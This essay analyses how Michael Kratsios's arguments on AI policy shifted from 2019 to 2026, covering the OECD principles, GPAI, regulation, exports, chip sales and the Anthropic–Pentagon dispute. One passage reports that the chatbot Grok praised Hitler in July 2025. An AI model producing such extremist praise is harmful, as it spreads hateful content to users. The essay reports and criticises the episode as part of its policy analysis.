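Kratsios wanted democracies to act together. He was in Paris to welcome the OECD AI Principles, the first AI principles that governments had agreed on together. According to the National Observer's *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (2019), the 42 countries that adopted them were the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

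Five principles concern AI itself. It should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be safe throughout its life, and have someone accountable for it. Five recommendations are for governments, which should invest in research, share data, make it easier to deploy trustworthy AI, train workers and cooperate across borders (Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*). Kratsios described the principles and recommendations as a call for "flexible, light touch policy environments". That reading is selective, because a government could just as well cite the principles on safety and accountability to support strict rules. The EU also endorses the principles.

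The American government had practical reasons to sign the OECD's AI principles. An OECD official told the National Observer that Washington wanted some control over international technology agreements and worried that Europeans were starting to set the world's rules. Writing for the US Commerce Department, Alexander (2019) called the OECD a place to "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*. So the principles were partly a way to contain European regulation, as well as a statement against China.

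The shared principles are not legally binding. Fortune (2019) called them "mostly fluffy stuff" but thought joining was better than staying out. Non-binding texts can matter later. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines influenced many national privacy laws, including Europe's. But they did so because governments turned them into binding law, a step Kratsios wanted allies not to rush.

The OECD principles failed almost at once as a test of who shares democratic values. In June 2019 ministers of the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed AI principles that drew heavily on the OECD's, as Project DisCo reported. The G20 text kept the clause on human rights and democratic values. China could endorse it because governments faced no penalty for ignoring it.

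The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was meant to go further by bringing governments and experts together to study how to develop AI responsibly. Canada and France announced the idea in 2018, and the United States was the only G7 country that refused to join. Kratsios told Fox News that the plan had been "overly focused on regulation" and had paid too little attention to research and commercial use. In May 2020 he announced in the Wall Street Journal that America would join.

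He gave two reasons for the change. The first was that the other members had narrowed the plan. In an Associated Press interview carried by LatestLY, he said the Americans had worked hard to rule out any role for GPAI in setting standards or making policy. The second was China's approach to AI. He admitted that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but said it considered this one important as a check on that approach (South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*). He told Fox News that China could not join because it was "not meeting the standards of those principles".

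These two reasons don't fit together well. Kratsios's most concrete worry was that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, as FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery* reported. A partnership that could not set standards was poorly suited to countering that. Kratsios might reply that democracies could have used it to agree on a position and then argue for it at the UN, but this would have required a well-organised body with a clear purpose, and GPAI did not become one. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) found that it struggled with its structure, budget and mission until the OECD absorbed it in 2024. By February 2026 Kratsios was rejecting global governance of AI altogether, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty,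 and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

### Whether existing law is enough

Three weeks after the draft memo appeared, Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado who was then running for president, wrote to Kratsios that the principles were "little more than gauzy generalities". He complained that they made only passing reference to privacy and barely discussed civil rights (*Bennet Criticizes Trump Administration's Lack of Seriousness to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2020). He thought they were vague enough to let industry challenge almost any rule in court and to give the White House an effective veto over regulators.

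Some of this was overstated. The White House could already delay most agencies' important rules before 2020. Bennet also wrote that the principles included no effort to coordinate with allies. That is true of the ten headings, but elsewhere in the draft Vought told agencies to discuss regulation with other countries. In the final version he asked them not to diverge needlessly from the risk-based rules of America's trading partners.

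Bennet's criticisms on research and immigration were stronger. The administration had proposed cutting billions of dollars from the National Science Foundation and had doubled its refusal rate for skilled-worker visas, although foreigners made up more than half of America's top AI talent. Kratsios could point to a plan to double federal spending on AI research by 2022, but he had no comparable answer on visas. The administration treated competition with China as a reason not to regulate companies, but not as a reason to admit the researchers those companies wanted to hire.

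The best defence of the memo is that America already had laws to protect the values Vought named. An employer who rejects applicants because they are women breaks the law whether a manager or an algorithm makes the choice. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission said that its old ban on unfair practices covered racially biased algorithms. Existing agencies also know their fields, and the FDA understands medical devices better than a new AI regulator would. Even Brookings, which disliked the memo's emphasis, praised Vought for preferring rules specific to each sector and use.

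Sector agencies are less suited to regulating general-purpose chatbots, which answer questions about medicine, law and money in the same conversation. Vought left such systems out. He called "general" AI theoretical in the draft, and the final memo still focuses on AI built for specialised tasks. That was reasonable in 2020, but the framework is now badly out of date.

Existing laws also protect people only if they can use them. A rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved, let alone how it worked. The administration was also loosening some of those laws. Brookings reported that a new housing rule would make it "impossible for plaintiffs to prove they were discriminated against by algorithms". A federal judge blocked the rule in October 2020, before it took effect, but the attempt weakens the claim that existing law made new protections unnecessary.

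Knight (2020) warned in *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI* that the principles might deter regulation when many people thought it increasingly necessary. Brookings explained that agencies would have to work through the ten principles as a checklist before they could issue a rule. Vought could answer that he had explicitly allowed for new rules and that a good one would pass. However, an agency had to explain much more if it wanted to regulate than if it did nothing, which gave busy officials a reason not to regulate.

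Roberts and colleagues compared the American and European strategies as a whole and judged the European one "ethically superior" at home because it put citizens' rights ahead of national competitiveness. Hine and Floridi, whose criticism of "American values" appeared in the previous section, co-wrote the paper, so its judgment is not independent of theirs. The comparison also slightly favours Europe because it compares a draft European law that nobody had yet had to enforce with American guidance already in place. Still, the paper seems right in its central finding that the EU was proposing enforceable limits on companies, while the White House was mostly proposing limits on regulators.

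Yet Roberts and colleagues also concede that Europe's shortage of leading technology companies makes it harder for Europeans to have technology that reflects their values, which supports Kratsios's argument. They cite the contact-tracing apps of the pandemic. Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all smartphones, gave full support only to apps that kept records of people's contacts on their own phones. France wanted a central database and could not persuade Apple to accommodate it. Here an American lead did help spread a value, privacy. But no American law required the two companies to protect it, so they could have chosen differently.

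## What his speeches of 2025 and 2026 kept and changed

When Kratsios returned to the White House in March 2025, he still wanted America to lead in AI and still disliked rules written before anyone had shown harm. But his reason for wanting that leadership had changed. He now said little about human rights and a good deal about which countries use American AI and how to win the others as customers.

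Kratsios had not entirely dropped the old theme. In an interview with Fox News before the AI Action Plan came out, he called China "probably one of the most sophisticated surveillance states in the world" and said that Chinese AI underpinned the surveillance. In Lisbon he had followed this point with an appeal for help from countries with shared values, but in this interview he followed it with a strategy he called "promote and protect", which meant getting more countries to use American technology while keeping the best chips from China.

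### A different lesson from Huawei

The White House published the AI Action Plan, which Kratsios's office had drafted, on 23 July 2025. The plan covers innovation, infrastructure and international engagement. On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The values argument began with a similar claim, that the leader in AI would spread its values.

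Kratsios discussed the plan a week later at the think tank CSIS, which published the conversation as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). Kharon, a company that researches security risks in business, noted that the plan had few direct mentions of China but that Kratsios brought up Huawei in less than ten minutes. He recalled spending "far too much time" asking foreign ministers to "rip and replace" Huawei's equipment. He said many refused because America had no attractive package to offer them, even though the West considered its own equipment better.

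In Lisbon, Kratsios had used Huawei to show what a Chinese supplier might do to its customers, but at CSIS he cited it as a sale America had lost. He made the point more bluntly at the Italian Embassy in Washington, where he said that a "highly subsidised stack" had still beaten "the more expensive Western alternative" (Decode39's *White House's Kratsios urges allies to align on trusted AI stack*). This is a fair reading of what happened, and he was in effect admitting that warnings about China had not persuaded enough buyers.

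His remedy was the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order on the day the Action Plan was released. American companies would assemble packages covering the whole AI stack, and the government would help with loans, guarantees and insurance. Kratsios explained that a technology manager at an American company is used to making cloud providers compete with each other, whereas a minister in a smaller country may just want something that works. Federal development banks that knew how to finance ports and aircraft now had to learn to finance computing. The programme started slowly, and in January 2026 Kratsios was still promising that a request for proposals would go out to industry soon.

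He gave one reason for exports that resembled his old argument. Governments will feed tax and health records into AI models to run public services, he said, and it would be "a huge problem" if the model wasn't American. This argument is stronger than the one about 5G, because a model that handles a benefits claim can influence the decision as well as leak the data. But he was describing a problem for the United States, and a minister in Brazil or Kenya could accept his point about sensitive records and conclude that they shouldn't go into an American model either.

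### Incheon, the Senate and the United Nations

Kratsios offered those ministers some reassurance on 5 August 2025, at a meeting of the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC in Incheon, South Korea. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he said that the American commitment "to property rights, to freedom, yes, even to endless lawsuits" would protect other countries' sovereignty. This is the best part of the values argument that he kept, because it explains how the protection would work. A company that expects to be sued if it breaks its promises has a reason to keep them. The protection is weaker against American intelligence agencies, because foreigners can rarely challenge them in American courts.

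China belongs to APEC, and Kratsios didn't name it. The model he warned against was Europe's, which he called one of "fear and overregulation".

In written testimony to the Senate on 10 September, Kratsios said Trump had made "global dominance in AI technology a mandate for my tenure". He also told senators that foreign adoption of American AI was as critical to leadership as having the best models. In 2019 he had measured the American lead by companies, investment and research papers, with little attention to foreign users.

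Later that month he told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also dismissed concern about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, as an "ideological fixation" (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*). Axios (2025) pointed out that this position may leave the United States outside any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

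### New Delhi compared with 2019

Kratsios's speech on 20 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi best shows the change. He led the American delegation, and AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted that he spoke shortly before an expected joint statement by the leaders. The full text, Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, does not contain the terms "China", "democracy", "human rights" or "freedom".

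| | Kratsios in 2019 | Kratsios in New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | The Chinese government and Huawei, by name | Unnamed "competitor nations" |
| Purpose of leadership | AI that reflects freedom, human rights and the rule of law | Prosperity and "human flourishing" through wide adoption |
| Request to partners | Keep Chinese suppliers out and avoid heavy regulation | Adopt American technology now and regulate locally |
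| Human rights | Central, with the Uyghurs as an example | Absent; he spoke of national sovereignty and control over data |
| International principles | Welcomed the OECD AI Principles | "We totally reject global governance of AI" |

Kratsios still referred to China by implication. He called America the only "AI superpower" willing to empower its partners, and promised supply chains with little risk of "backdoors", the hidden access he had accused Huawei of providing. In Lisbon he had described Chinese officials as using technology for control, but in New Delhi he said that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" encouraged bureaucratic centralisation and so increased the danger of "tyrannical control". He gave no example of a safety rule that had done this, and the claim needs one, because the best-documented cases of AI repression come from a government that intended it.

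His rejection of global governance is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the OECD principles he welcomed in 2019 were never binding and he did not renounce them in New Delhi. But he told his audience not to join "purely symbolic" efforts, and a critic could easily apply that phrase to the principles.

The bigger change is China's place in the argument. In 2020 Kratsios justified joining the Global Partnership on AI as a check on China's approach. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, use similar reasoning against the present policy. They argue that China is winning over developing countries at the UN, and that its technical rules carry the Communist Party's political preferences. One example is a safety benchmark from a government think tank that covers "sensitive politics". If other countries adopt such standards, Chinese companies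 will find it easier to export and American companies will find it harder. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that Chinese diplomacy on AI may be more show than substance, but they still have a worry that Kratsios once had. His answer is that good products will set the standards, though the Huawei story counts against it. Trump kept to the same line in September 2026, according to Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*.

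### Regulation and "hypothetical" harms

Kratsios's views on regulation changed least. He still wanted existing agencies to regulate each use of AI separately, and his standard example was still the FDA and medical diagnostics. At CSIS he complained, much as he had in February 2020, that Europeans used "antiquated" categories of high and low risk, although the EU had since adopted a law with four levels of risk. He also backed work on Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill to let companies test AI products with some federal rules waived (Tech Policy Press).

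At a House hearing on 14 January 2026, a congressman asked how policymakers should prepare for AI that improves itself. Kratsios favoured funding research, but said regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" could do more harm than good (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*).

Four months later, the cyber risk from AI was no longer hypothetical. Anthropic, an American AI company, had built a model called Mythos that was very good at finding security flaws in software, and had decided not to release it publicly. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, an interview from May 2026, Kratsios said the risk "obviously is here now". He added that the government also needed to be able to test models for biological and nuclear dangers, because future models might be highly capable in those areas.

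He had already called such testing an important federal responsibility at CSIS. But this position is in tension with his rule about hypothetical harms. A government that waits for proof before it hires biologists and builds tests will have neither when a dangerous model appears. Kratsios seems to accept this for testing, but he has not explained why the same reasoning should never apply to regulation.

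### Sovereignty and reliance

In New Delhi Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that no country can build the whole AI stack alone, so those that try will fall behind. He therefore thought a country should buy the best components now while its own companies develop theirs. He is right that no country can build the whole stack alone, since even Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He said American firms would build data centres that the customer would own, and promised that America was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in".

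In the Milken interview he described the goal differently. When asked what winning the AI race meant, he answered "adoption, adoption, adoption", then asked how America could make sure that developing countries "are actually reliant on the American tech stack".

A customer can own a data centre and still rely on America for replacement chips, software updates and export licences. That may be a good deal, but it falls short of the independence Kratsios offered in New Delhi. He himself said in the same interview that the Pentagon's reliance on a single AI vendor was "obviously not in the best interests of the department". The American stack includes competing companies, so depending on it is safer than depending on one firm, unless Washington restricts exports from all of them at once.

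Open models would give customers more real control, because customers can run them themselves and nobody can take back a model once it is downloaded. Kratsios promoted them for this reason. But at the January hearing Representative Sheri Biggs told him that China was starting to take the lead in open models. He replied that Chinese companies give models away because they are behind, and that he wanted "a viable American option". A government that cares about sovereignty has reason to consider the Chinese models too, whatever the motive for releasing them.

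Sovereignty also helps a country's citizens only if their government respects their rights. Kratsios offered partners "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control". A repressive government could accept that offer and use American AI to watch its critics. He set no condition in New Delhi to prevent this, though preventing such uses had been the moral point of the 2019 argument.

### Values as a property of model outputs

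On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars agencies from buying ideologically biased language models, and its main example of such bias is the promotion of diversity, equity and inclusion. Kratsios told senators that the order would encourage companies to remove ideological obstacles to accuracy.

The order makes sense only if an American company can build a model with the wrong values. In 2019 Kratsios wrote and spoke as if AI took its values from the country that led in the technology. The new position is more realistic, since American models differ in their politics, but it requires somebody to decide which answers are biased.

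At the January hearing, Representative Valerie Foushee asked Kratsios what counted as a "truthful output" and how the administration determined the truth. He would not say, and referred her three times to a memo by the budget office. Representative Laura Friedman then raised Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had praised Hitler in July 2025 and which the government had since bought for federal agencies. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the purchase. When she asked whether he would end contracts with companies whose AI violated basic decency, he answered that employees who misuse AI should be held accountable, although her complaint was about the model.

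Kratsios presented the order to foreign ministers in Incheon as part of America's AI strategy, though he could fairly say that purchasing is not his office's job. In New Delhi he promised them models "without embedded political orthodoxies". That promise has some force because some Chinese models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics. But it is narrower than the promise of human rights and dignity in his Bloomberg article, since an AI system free of political slogans can still discriminate against job applicants or track protesters.

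### Selling chips to China

Kratsios also changed his position on chips. In the Fox News interview he wanted to keep high-end chips from China because they would help it catch up. By the CSIS event the administration had decided to allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and he said America was "not necessarily cutting everything off from China". In January 2026 he defended sales of the much more powerful H200.

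He said that sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, that American companies had to have enough supply first, and that Chinese firms could not use the chips in data centres abroad. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips still could not be sold to China. These restrictions are real and fit a policy of staying ahead while still earning money from China.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, objected that the H200 could help design nuclear weapons or nerve agents. Kratsios replied that the Chinese "already have access to chips" that can do such work. That is a weak defence, because a country can have some chips without having enough, and by this reasoning export controls would lose much of their point once a few chips had got through. Foster also asked about sales to Saudi Arabia. Kratsios said the government could see who the end users were when they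 applied for a licence, but he did not say how it would know what they did with the chips afterwards.

The safeguards he described in 2025 and 2026 dealt with smuggling, military advantage and competition with American cloud companies. He did not mention domestic surveillance as a reason to refuse a sale. In Lisbon he had said America was limiting exports to human rights abusers.

### Why the values language faded

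One explanation is that values were always secondary to dominance. Kratsios called the American AI Initiative a strategy for dominance in September 2019, and in July 2026 he still told Congress that America's "technological dominance cannot be taken for granted" (ChinaTechNews' *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026)). He kept that goal, apparently unweakened, after dropping the values argument, which suggests the goal had never depended on it. But this shows only that dominance mattered more to him than values. He gave detailed accounts of Chinese repression in 2019, when a speech about market share would have been easier, and nothing in the later texts shows that he was insincere.

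Perhaps he now takes the values for granted and expects exports to spread them. He came closest to saying this in January 2026, when he told the House that international standards should "align with American values" so that American technology would spread more easily. He was treating shared values as a means of selling technology, whereas in Lisbon he had treated leadership as a means of protecting values. The explanation fits privacy and data security reasonably well, since a supplier can build them into a product, but it fits human rights badly because they depend on how the buyer uses the product.

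The audience had changed too. In 2019 he was mostly trying to persuade Europeans to reject Huawei, while in Incheon and New Delhi he was selling to countries that trade with China and may resent lectures. This accounts for his silence about China there, but not his silence about democracy, because India is the world's largest democracy and the word would have flattered his hosts. At the Italian Embassy, before a European ally, he did call China America's only real rival and said that "we as the West should come together". But his case, as Decode39 reported it, was about trusted equipment, subsidies and growth. It left out human rights, as did his Milken interview, which had an American audience.

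The nearest thing to a direct test came in that interview, when Julia Boorstin said that Anthropic did not want the military to use its AI without restrictions, and that the Pentagon had responded by blacklisting the company as a supply chain risk. She asked how he was advising the government to use Anthropic. Kratsios said soldiers needed "the best possible tools" and that the other major AI companies had now agreed to supply models for classified work. He did not discuss which military uses of AI a democracy should rule out, or whether a company should be penalized for trying to rule some out.

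In 2019 Kratsios based his case against Huawei on the claim that a Chinese company cannot refuse its government. Anthropic could and did refuse the US government, so the contrast he drew between Chinese and American companies still holds. But Anthropic lost government business for refusing, and Kratsios passed up an obvious chance to say that the freedom to refuse was one of the American values he had once wanted AI to reflect.
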